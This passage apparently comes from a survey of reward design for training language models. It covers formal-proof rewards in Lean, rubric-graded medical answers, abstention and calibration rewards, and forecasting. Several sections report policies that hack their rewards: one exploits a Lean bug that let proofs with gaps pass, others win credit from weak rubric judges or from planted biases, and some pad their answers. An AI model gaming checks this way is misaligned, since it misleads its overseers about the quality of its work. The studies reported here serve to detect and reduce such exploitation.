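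Neither number is an error rate. Many findings were only warnings, such as a division with no condition to rule out a zero divisor. A language model the team used to filter the warnings on ProverBench, one of the five collections, removed about a third of them. The versions also overlap, so the same fault can be counted several times. Half of the 398 proven faults were in ProverBench and involved axioms or placeholders that Lean treats as already proved. On the other hand, the programs could not detect a statement that was consistent but differed in meaning from the original.

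Some faults make a true statement false. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, it stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. One problem in the audit concerns the set M of numbers a² + 1 and the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. With ordinary subtraction, N contains 1, 2, 5, 10 and so on, which includes everything in M. In the Lean version, b² − 4b cannot fall below zero, so the smallest number in N is 5. M still contains 2, so the claim that N includes all of M is false.

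A policy can never prove such a statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two theorem-proving models on 20 problems with proven faults, and neither model solved any. After the team corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two. In training, an unprovable statement only wastes attempts. Statements that are too weak do more damage, because the policy earns reward for proving something easier than intended. For instance, one olympiad problem requires proving an inequality and finding when its two sides are equal, but a widely used Lean version omits the second part.

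A policy can also exploit the software around the kernel. In older versions of Lean, a search command called "apply?" could leave a gap in a proof without triggering an error, and the kernel never checked the theorem. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning, relied on this bug, which Lean's developers have since fixed. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect models trained this way to exploit any loophole that raises their reward, so they recommend the strictest available checks during training.

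### Checking that the statement means what it should

Comparing a formal statement with the original question requires understanding both. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested language models on this task, using 92 problems with known faults. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the faults, but only 24% of its warnings were right. Such a judge is useful for deciding which statements people should read first, but using it to supply the reward would bring back the weaknesses of judge-based rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that translates answers into formal language and then tries to prove them. Despite the proof step, its precision was 84.5%, so about one in six of the answers it accepted was wrong.

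A suspiciously easy proof can reveal a bad translation. Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, solved a weaker version of a problem than the mathematician Paul Erdős had intended, and people noticed the mistake only because the proof was trivial. Some mathematicians now look for such proofs. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) used an AI auditor whose instructions described a simpler proof or disproof than expected as a welcome sign of a faulty translation.

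*The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), a paper in geometry, treats vacuity as the most important failure that Lean cannot exclude. Its authors had an AI agent spend several hours trying to prove a stronger result than they thought possible, since success would have suggested an error in their definitions or assumptions. They also formally proved results they had first assumed from the literature, and read the main statements themselves. Failing to find a contradiction is reassuring, but even a consistent statement may not mean what its authors intended.

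Even if every true statement had a formal proof, someone would still have to decide whether a given statement expressed the original question, so this problem does not depend on Gödel's and Tarski's theorems about the limits of formal systems. Formal proof makes the job much smaller. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Anthropic's AI agents produced a formal proof of it in September 2026 with about 13 million lines of code, and experts accepted the result. They could tell what the theorem said without reading all those lines. Research questions that rest on many specialised definitions are harder to check.

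### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's recent mathematical results indicate how much checking remains with and without Lean. On 6 October 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. All ten results that OpenAI announced in August had one, according to Quartz (2026).

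A day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript. It revised 14 others. Formalizing the argument would have exposed the error. A company representative said OpenAI had released about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

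Mathematicians have to check the unformalised proofs by reading them, and some are barely readable. A contributor to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) says a senior colleague would have thrown out one of the papers as a journal editor. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a specialist in formal proof at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified.

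The formalised results needed less checking, but someone still had to confirm that the formal statements matched the original problems. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done so.

Even when a Lean proof establishes the correct statement, it may not verify the written argument published with it. In an earlier case, in September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, as a written paper with a Lean proof. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team later found that the two did not correspond. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, Lean's kernel has checked only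 one of them, and mathematicians still have to check whether the written argument is valid.

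## Medical and scientific answers graded by rubric

Comparing a response with a single reference answer works poorly for many medical questions. When a parent asks what to do about a toddler's fever, a good reply gives several pieces of advice, avoids dangerous advice and explains when to get help, but two good replies may have few sentences in common. A response can also agree with the reference and add something harmful, or leave out half of it and still be fine. Lean can check a proof because the theorem states exactly what the proof has to establish, whereas the parent's question doesn't specify what a good reply has to contain.

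A rubric replaces the question "Is this a good answer?" with smaller questions that a judge can answer yes or no. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) trace rubrics to educational assessment in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. They expect each criterion to be clear enough that different evaluators independently reach the same verdict.

### From criteria to a reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the training-data supplier Scale AI turned such lists into training rewards. They collected about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 scientific ones, each with a reference answer. Language models wrote the criteria because using experts, though preferable, would be expensive for so many prompts. Given each question and its reference answer, the model wrote 7 to 20 criteria and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a mistake to avoid).

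One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a man with a severe excess of acid in his blood should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents but recommends starting with about 150, because correcting too quickly is risky. The rubric makes both the formula and the figure of 150 essential. If that dose were wrong, the rubric would still reward it.

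The model that writes the rubric can also copy mistakes from the question. One chemistry question asks how "immulcifiers" (apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers") affect solubility. A heavily weighted criterion in the rubric requires the response to explain how immulcifiers work, so a response that pointed out the mistake could lose marks.

During training, a judge decides whether the response meets each criterion. If c_j is 1 when the response meets criterion j and 0 when it does not, and w_j is the criterion's weight, the reward is

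r = (w₁c₁ + … + w_kc_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k).

Gunjal and colleagues weighted essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3 and pitfalls at 0.9. A response earns a pitfall's weight by avoiding the mistake. The table applies these weights to three responses to the parent's question, using four invented criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
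| Names both trouble breathing and unusual drowsiness as reasons to get urgent help | 1.0 | met | met | not met |
| Avoids recommending aspirin | 0.9 | met | not met | met |
| Advises frequent drinks | 0.7 | met | met | met |
| Explains that fever is usually a reaction to infection | 0.3 | not met | met | met |
| **Reward** | | 2.6/2.9 = 0.90 | 2.0/2.9 = 0.69 | 1.9/2.9 = 0.66 |

If these were the only responses in the group, GRPO would give them advantages of about +1.40, −0.54 and −0.86. Response B recommends aspirin, which can cause a rare but dangerous illness in children, yet the update would discourage B less than C.

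With a single criterion of weight 1, such as "gives the answer 72", the formula reduces to ordinary RLVR, so Gunjal and colleagues describe RLVR as a special case of rubric rewards. But the general case lacks the objective check that made RLVR dependable, because a language model decides whether c_j is 1.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version without the formula, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response one rating from 1 to 10. This version did best overall, but it makes it harder to tell why a response received its score.

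### Results in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested the trained model on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations for which physicians wrote the rubrics. They report a score up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than after training with a judge that rated responses from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In science, the gain on GPQA-Diamond was up to 7%.

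GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test, so the science result shows that rubric training helped the policy choose correct answers, but not that it improved the policy's explanations. The medical test required free-form answers, but GPT-4o-mini both graded them and supplied the training rewards. A policy that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini would therefore have scored well on the test.

In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 of HealthBench's own conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

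| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10, without guidance | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer added about 8 points to the unguided rating, as did a rubric written without the reference. A rubric based on the reference added 12. When models had a good answer to work from, their rubrics worked about as well as the physicians'. HealthBench becomes a less informative test once it is also a source of training data, because a policy can improve its score by learning what HealthBench's rubrics tend to reward.

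Removing the pitfalls from the rubrics made no difference to the score. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models are poor at predicting which mistakes a policy will make. Careless wording may also have contributed. The researchers intended to phrase each pitfall so that a good response would meet it, but the one in the bicarbonate rubric begins "Does not mention the risks", so a judge could reward a response for omitting the risks.

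### Training against a weak judge and a strong one

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a later study from Scale AI, examines how much of the improvement during rubric training is real. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 scientific ones. They ran the training twice for each subject and changed only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that costs substantially more to run.

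A panel of three frontier models that played no part in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the responses with the same rubrics. On responses the model gave before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects.

Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues picked out the criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. They define the exploitation rate as

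(weight of the new credits that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all new credits).

If the policy gains credit for criteria with a total weight of 10, and the whole panel rejects the credit for 4 of that 10, the rate is 40%. A credit isn't counted as wrong if even one panel member approves it, so the measure is conservative.

| Subject | Training judge | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
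| Medicine | weak | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | weak | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | strong | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | strong | stayed between 19% and 28% |

Some of the new credits may be noise, since a judge that grades a criterion inconsistently will sometimes credit it by chance. But a constant level of inconsistency would not make the rate rise. Under the weak judge, the training reward also kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same increase of about 25 points in medicine, so the problem was not limited to small models.

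Results on HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, were similar. The medical policy trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still at 31.6% at the end.

A designer who watched only the weak judge's reward would have seen no reason to stop at step 200. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that requires no outside judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write responses, and calculate how probable those responses would have been without the rubric. Their measure, the self-internalization gap, is

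Δ = (average log-probability per token without the rubric) − (average log-probability per token with it).

Suppose a typical token has a probability of 0.6 when the policy is given the rubric and 0.5 when it is not. Then Δ = ln 0.5 − ln 0.6, or about −0.18. This gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In all four runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, while the weak judge's reward peaked at or near the end of training.

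Scores in the same experiment depended heavily on whether the model could see the criteria. Before training, the model scored 75% with the panel when it was shown the medical rubric. The policy trained with the weak judge never exceeded 38% without seeing the rubric. Some of this difference must come from copying, because many criteria state the required fact outright.

### How judges credit what is missing

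Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to describe and sort all 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs, and found three kinds of mistake. The rubric for the parent's question can illustrate them.

In 36% of cases, the judge accepted a response that met only part of a compound requirement. The fever rubric requires two warning signs, so a judge makes this mistake by crediting a response that mentions trouble breathing but not drowsiness. In another 35%, the judge treated an implied point as stated. For example, it might credit "see a doctor if you are worried" as covering the warning signs, because a worried parent would presumably notice them. In the remaining 29%, the judge matched the topic rather than the exact claim, as it would if it credited general remarks about diet as advice to offer frequent drinks.

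GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but both judges made the three kinds in nearly the same proportions, which hardly changed during training. Rubric writers could probably prevent many of the partial credits by splitting each compound criterion in two. Vague matching is harder to prevent, since a criterion has to allow for different wording.

### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

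A perfect judge would make none of these verifier errors, but the rubric could still contain a specification error. To look for one, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the responses of the medical policy trained with the strong judge with those of the original model on 500 prompts. The panel judged each pair once with the rubric and once without it.

After ties were excluded, 432 prompts remained. With the rubric, a majority of the panel preferred the trained policy on 373 of them (86%). Without it, a majority preferred the original model on 355 (82%). The judges without the rubric also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

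| Quality | Original model | After rubric training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The way the rubrics were weighted may explain this. Criteria that reward a response for including something carried 90% of the weight, while those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried under 9%. Only 3.6% of the weight went to checking whether the response was true. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than foreseeing every way an answer could mislead.

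The policy's responses nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and contained more factual claims, including more false ones. The proportion of false claims had almost no association with how many required items a response included. The longer answers therefore seem to contain more errors mainly because they make more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that these are correlations and do not prove that the balance of the rubric caused the decline.

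In both medicine and science, overall quality dropped more than twice as much after training with the weak judge as with the strong one. But even in science with the strong judge, the trained policy's responses won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons with the original model's.

Mahmoud and colleagues instructed the rubric-free judges to rank a short, fully accurate answer above a long list with several mistakes. This rule is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the original model's short answers. On HealthBench conversations, where the trained policy's answers were less bloated, the judges preferred the original model on only 57% of prompts. No doctors compared the two sets of responses.

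### How reliable the panel is

The panel's verdicts are also an imperfect reference. Mahmoud and colleagues checked them against about 3,200 expert labels in medicine and a similar number in science. They scored each grader by macro-F1, which averages how well the grader identifies the criteria a response meets and those it fails, out of 100. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

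GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80 in both subjects, so by this measure it was as good as the panel. When the panel unanimously rejects a criterion that GPT-OSS-120B has credited, the panel may be wrong, so the exploitation rates of 15% to 28% under the strong judge are uncertain. The rise in exploitation under the weak judge is more convincing because, in medicine, HealthBench scores fell at the same time. The panel members also agreed with one another on at least 95% of criteria, so they may share mistakes that a vote cannot correct.

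### Planting a bias in the judge

An ordinary judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed in which they know the answer. They take an ordinary judge's rubric score and add 0.5 whenever the response shows a feature they have chosen:

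training reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0).

The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a certain format. Wang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, one for instruction following and one from HealthBench. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bias, starting between step 68 and step 478.

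On each dataset, exploitation began earlier for features that were more common in good responses. If good answers contain a favoured word, ordinary training makes the word more frequent, so the policy receives the bonus more often. Self-praise was more common in poor responses, and the policy took more than 450 steps to start exploiting it. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8% on HealthBench before training and 47.4% after training without a planted bias, but only 36.1% after training with the bonus for self-praise. It still scored slightly higher than before training with the bonuses for words and blessings.

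Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that looks for the start of exploitation in the training records. The agent sees the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not which part of a score is the bonus. It detected exploitation in all six runs and placed its start within about 20 steps of the actual point, on average. A designer could use the agent to decide when to intervene, but Wang and colleagues did not test any way of preventing the exploitation.

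### Dropping criteria at random

A policy can learn a trick that satisfies the same criterion on every prompt, such as opening each answer with a list to look well organised. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes such tricks less reliable by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step. It scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

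Their argument concerns how much noise this adds. Let δ_k be the response's verdict on criterion k minus the group's average verdict, so that the response's lead over its group is the sum of w_kδ_k. If each criterion has an independent probability f of being absent, then

average lead = (1 − f) Σ w_kδ_k,

variance of the lead = f(1 − f) Σ w_k²δ_k².

Suppose response D leads by 0.5 on one criterion of weight 4, and response E leads by 0.5 on each of four criteria of weight 1. With the full rubric, both lead by 2. If f is 0.5, both lead by 1 on average, but the standard deviation is 1 for D and only 0.5 for E. D's lead is noisier because it depends on a single criterion, and this noise should slow the learning of one-criterion tricks. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

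They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger outside judge. They tested the models on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 HealthBench prompts, and ResearchQA, a collection of research questions. The table gives the outside judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. The last column averages the scores from steps 400 to 600.

| Test | Criteria dropped | Best score | Late in training |
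|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | none | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| HealthBench-Hard | about half | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| ResearchQA | none | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| ResearchQA | about half | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. The best scores were similar with and without dropout, so it would help much less if a designer could recognise the peak and stop training there. The benefit also varied. For the smallest model, dropping half the criteria made no difference on HealthBench-Hard, and for the largest, dropping 60% was slightly worse than dropping none.

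Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which weaken the method. If three criteria cover the same thing and each independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises this to 50%. Yang and colleagues found that this change further improved the outside judge's scores at every model size.

In the fever example, if a training step dropped the aspirin criterion, response B, which recommends aspirin, would score 2.0/2.0 = 1.00, while the safer response A would score 1.7/2.0 = 0.85. The criterion still counts over many steps, but some updates favour dangerous advice. Dropout also cannot add a missing criterion, so a rubric with no penalty for false claims still has none. Yang and colleagues did not test for this, since their outside judge also marked responses by rubric.

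### Checking some criteria by rule

Some criteria do not need a judge's opinion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Huawei, describes a method in which a language model extracts a value from the response and a fixed rule compares it with the correct one. The model does not see the correct value, so it cannot copy it by mistake. For the bicarbonate question, the model could extract the recommended dose and a rule could check whether it was close to 150. A judge still grades the criteria that no rule can check.

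Yu and colleagues also changed how the criteria combine. A response that clearly fails any essential criterion gets zero reward, however many others it meets. In the fever example, response C would get zero because it omits the warning signs. Response B would also get zero if the rubric made avoiding aspirin essential.

On questions about images, charts and documents, the method beat ordinary RLVR by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average across 15 benchmarks and three sets of training data. In a test on 1,000 deliberately faulty responses, the fixed rules reduced how often the judge wrongly credited criteria, from 15.1% to 11.5% when the response never gave a final answer and from 21.2% to 18.0% when the response was designed to fool it. These reductions are modest, and a policy could still learn to exploit the remaining errors.

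Rules could check about 61% of the criteria in this data. Yu and colleagues did not test the method in medicine, where the share would probably be lower because many criteria require a statement that can be worded in many ways.

### Updating the rubric during training

A designer could also add criteria as the policy's new faults appear. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work that revises rubrics during training by comparing pairs of responses. They suggest this as a next step, along with giving penalties more weight, but tested neither. Updating the rubric addresses specification error more directly than dropout does, because it can add criteria the original lacked. If responses triple in length, for instance, a new criterion can penalise padding. Yang and colleagues point out that writing criteria against known faults takes extra work, which dropout avoids.

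A new criterion helps only if the judge can apply it. Any capable model can detect that a response is too long. But the judge can apply the criterion "contains no false medical claims" only if it can identify which claims are false, and it may have the same gaps in medical knowledge as the policy it is grading.

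## Factual claims, forecasts and scientific theories

Many factual questions have recorded answers, such as when a treaty took effect or which enzyme a drug blocks, and a judge that doesn't know the answer can look it up. The answer to a forecasting question is not yet recorded but will be by a certain date. Decisive evidence about a scientific theory may take centuries to arrive. In all three cases, the correctness function c does not depend on anyone's taste, so the designer's main problem is deciding what to reward before the value of c is known.

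### Paying the policy to admit ignorance

Ordinary RLVR gives "I don't know" the same reward as a wrong answer. If a policy has a 10% chance of guessing the year of an obscure treaty correctly, it does better to guess than to admit ignorance, which never earns a reward. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

If the policy's answer is right with probability p, answering has an expected reward of

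p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

which is greater than 0 only when p is above 50%. A designer who wants more caution can raise the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to k. Answering then pays when

p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k/(1 + k).

With k = 3, the policy should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right, and with k = 9, the threshold is 90%.

Suppose the policy writes eight responses to one question, of which two are correct, four are wrong and two abstain. The table compares the GRPO advantages under a two-valued reward, which counts abstaining as wrong, with those under the three-valued reward.

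| Response | Number | Advantage, two values | Advantage, three values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | +1.73 | +1.51 |
| Abstains | 2 | −0.58 | +0.30 |
| Wrong | 4 | −0.58 | −0.90 |

The three-valued reward makes abstaining more likely on this question because the policy's answers are usually wrong. If most of its answers were right, the group's mean reward would be above zero and abstaining would have a negative advantage.

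Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a collection of factual questions with reference answers, and used Llama-3.3-70B to compare each response with the reference. They tested the models on CRAG and three other collections. The table shows the averages for Llama-3.1-8B with retrieved documents. R-Tuning is an older method that trains a model by imitation to say "I don't know" to questions it never answered correctly in 256 attempts.

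| Training | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| R-Tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| Two-valued reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-valued reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The three-valued reward produced 7.8 percentage points fewer correct answers and 28.9 points fewer wrong answers than the two-valued reward. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 0.27 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. Wei and colleagues' main measure, the correct percentage minus the wrong percentage, weights the two equally, as the training reward does.

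The policy also seems to abstain on the right questions. On CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while the policy trained with only two reward values was wrong nearly every time.

False negatives do more harm when a policy can abstain. In the earlier experiments on general questions, a policy learned nearly as much from rules that rejected many correct answers as from a better reward. But suppose a policy is right 70% of the time and the rule accepts only 60% of its correct answers. It then gets credit for 42% of its answers, which is below the 50% threshold, so it learns to abstain even though most of its answers are correct. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judge with string matching, the policy abstained on nearly everything. It was wrong on only 3.6% of CRAG questions, but it got essentially none right.

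### Checking a long answer claim by claim

A biography of a chemist may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so a single verdict on the whole response gives the policy little to learn from. A designer can instead have a language model split the response into separate claims, search for sources on each one, and ask a judge whether the sources support it. The simplest reward is the proportion of claims that the sources support.

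A policy can exploit this reward by making few claims. If a detailed biography makes 20 claims and the sources support 18, it scores 0.90. A response containing only "Marie Curie was a scientist" scores 1.00. Among longer responses, the reward favours well-known facts, even if they do not answer the question.

Counting claims instead of taking the proportion removes the advantage of saying little. If each supported claim adds 1 and each unsupported claim subtracts 3, the biography scores 18 − 6 = 12 and the single sentence scores 1. As with abstention, including a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim is more than 75% likely to be supported. But the policy can now gain by padding, since a hundred trivial facts would score far more than the biography. The designer can cap the number of claims that count and ask a judge whether each is relevant. The reward then depends partly on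 the judge's opinion again, and a policy may learn to exploit the judge, as policies exploited the rubric judges.

Support from a source is also only a proxy for truth. The check will accept a false story that several websites repeat, and reject a true but obscure fact that no retrieved page mentions. It also can't detect when true claims are combined in a misleading way. "The director resigned in May" and "Auditors found the fraud in June" may both be accurate, but together they suggest that the director left because of the fraud, even if the real reason was ill health.

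### Rewarding a stated probability

A doctor deciding whether to order a test would learn more from "70% likely" than from an unqualified answer or "I don't know". If the policy is meant to state probabilities, the reward should be highest when it states the probability it has reason to believe.

The Brier score has this property. If the policy gives an event a probability of q, its score is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not, and lower is better. When the true probability is p, the expected score is

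p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The policy cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when q = p. For an event with a probability of 0.7, an honest forecast of 0.7 scores 0.21 on average, a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 and a forecast of 1 scores 0.30.

The distance between the forecast and the outcome must be squared. Without squaring, the honest forecast would receive an average penalty of 0.42 and a claim of certainty only 0.30, so the policy would learn to exaggerate. Statisticians call a score proper if honest forecasting is the best strategy.

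Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add the Brier score to ordinary RLVR on questions with known answers. The policy writes an answer and its confidence q in that answer. If a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = a − (q − a)².

A policy that states its true confidence earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be right. If an answer is right with probability p, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². Nonsense given with a confidence of 0 avoids any penalty in the second term, but its total reward is 0.

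Some proper scores would encourage nonsense. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to what happened. With this score in place of the Brier term, an honest policy would expect

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

If a logarithmic score were added to the reward for correctness, an answer with an even chance of being right would earn about −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for deliberate nonsense. Damani and colleagues show that bounded proper scores avoid this problem. The logarithmic score is not bounded, since its penalty for a confident mistake can grow indefinitely.

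They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several passages, and removed relevant passages from many of them so that the model would often have reason for doubt. After ordinary RLVR, the model was right 63.0% of the time. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the proportion of answers that are correct, was 0.37. A model that claimed near certainty about everything would have about the same error at that accuracy. With the combined reward, accuracy was 62.1% and the calibration error was 0.03.

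The improvement partly carried over to six other collections of questions, where the calibration error was 0.46 after ordinary RLVR and 0.21 with the combined reward. The policy's confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average, so a low calibration error on questions with known answers does not guarantee reliable confidence elsewhere.

### Training on events that have already happened

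A designer can score a forecast in the same way once the outcome is known. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. Traders there buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price roughly measures how likely they think the event is. One question was whether Apple would launch an iPhone SE on 19 February.

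For each question, Turtel and colleagues chose a random date on which the question was still open and gave the policy news headlines from before that date. The policy output its reasoning and a probability, and its reward was the negative Brier score. In a second experiment, they added 100,000 questions that a language model had generated from sources such as news articles.

The researchers did not have to wait for the outcomes, because the events had already happened and the model had not been shown the results. But the answer may leak. For example, a news site may update an old article, so that a headline dated Monday reports Tuesday's result. Turtel and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to search for such headlines and removed the affected questions from the test. They also tested the model only on forecasts dated after the last outcome in the training data.

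A subtler leak comes from choosing only resolved questions. If a question asks whether a minister will resign before December and it resolves in June, the answer must be yes. The test therefore included only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed.

The policy, a 14-billion-parameter model, was trained on each question once, in chronological order. The table gives the results on 1,265 test questions. A forecaster that always answered 50% would score 0.25. The ReMax algorithm subtracts a baseline from the reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. The ReMax forecasts combine seven runs of the trained model.

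| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained with modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| Trained with ReMax | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training made the model considerably more accurate than o1, then a leading reasoning model, but the market was still much more accurate. The model's forecasts nevertheless contained some information that the market price lacked. In a simulation with one small bet per question, the ReMax model made a profit of $52 on an outlay of $433, almost entirely on questions where the market price was between 40% and 60%.

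### Why standard GRPO produces overconfident forecasts

The modified GRPO in the table omits the division by the standard deviation. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and some were exactly 0. Without the division, 7.9% of the forecasts were in those ranges.

To see why, suppose an event has a true probability of 0.9 and a group contains two forecasts, 0.85 and 0.95. They are equally far from the truth, so training should favour neither. The table shows the advantage of the 0.95 forecast. The 0.85 forecast has the same advantage with the opposite sign.

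| Outcome | Probability | Mean subtracted | Also divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.9 | +0.01 | +1 |
| Event does not happen | 0.1 | −0.09 | −1 |
| **Average** | | **0** | **+0.8** |

The higher forecast usually gains a little and occasionally loses a lot, and the gains and losses cancel exactly. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the rare large loss count no more than a common small gain, so the policy's forecasts drift towards certainty.

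*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this analysis to questions with several possible outcomes. If outcome k has a true probability of q_k, and σ_k is the standard deviation of the forecasts' scores when k occurs, then for large groups the division pushes the policy towards a probability proportional to q_k/σ_k. In the example, these values are 0.9/0.01 = 90 and 0.1/0.09 = 1.1, so the update pushes the forecast towards about 99% instead of 90%. Ye and colleagues trained with and without the division, and found that it made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the outcome rated most likely was the right one, so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

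### Learning to search for evidence

Turtel and colleagues gave their policy a fixed list of headlines, whereas Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model released in July 2025, to find its own evidence. At each forecast date, the policy can search an archive of news available by that date, read articles and run calculations before giving a probability for every outcome. The training data consisted of 1,028 Polymarket events. Most were used at several forecast dates, which produced 3,965 tasks. All the dates fell between August 2025 and February 2026, after the model's release, so it could not have memorised the outcomes.

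The test used 230 events from March to May 2026. The Brier score for questions with several possible outcomes adds up the squared errors for all of them. This gives a yes-or-no question twice the score it would get under the earlier formula, so these scores are not comparable with those of Turtel and colleagues.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Likeliest outcome correct |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.771 | 22.9% |
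| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.731 | 41.6% |
| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 47.2% |
| Trained on several dates per event | 0.626 | 50.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.624 | 50.0% |

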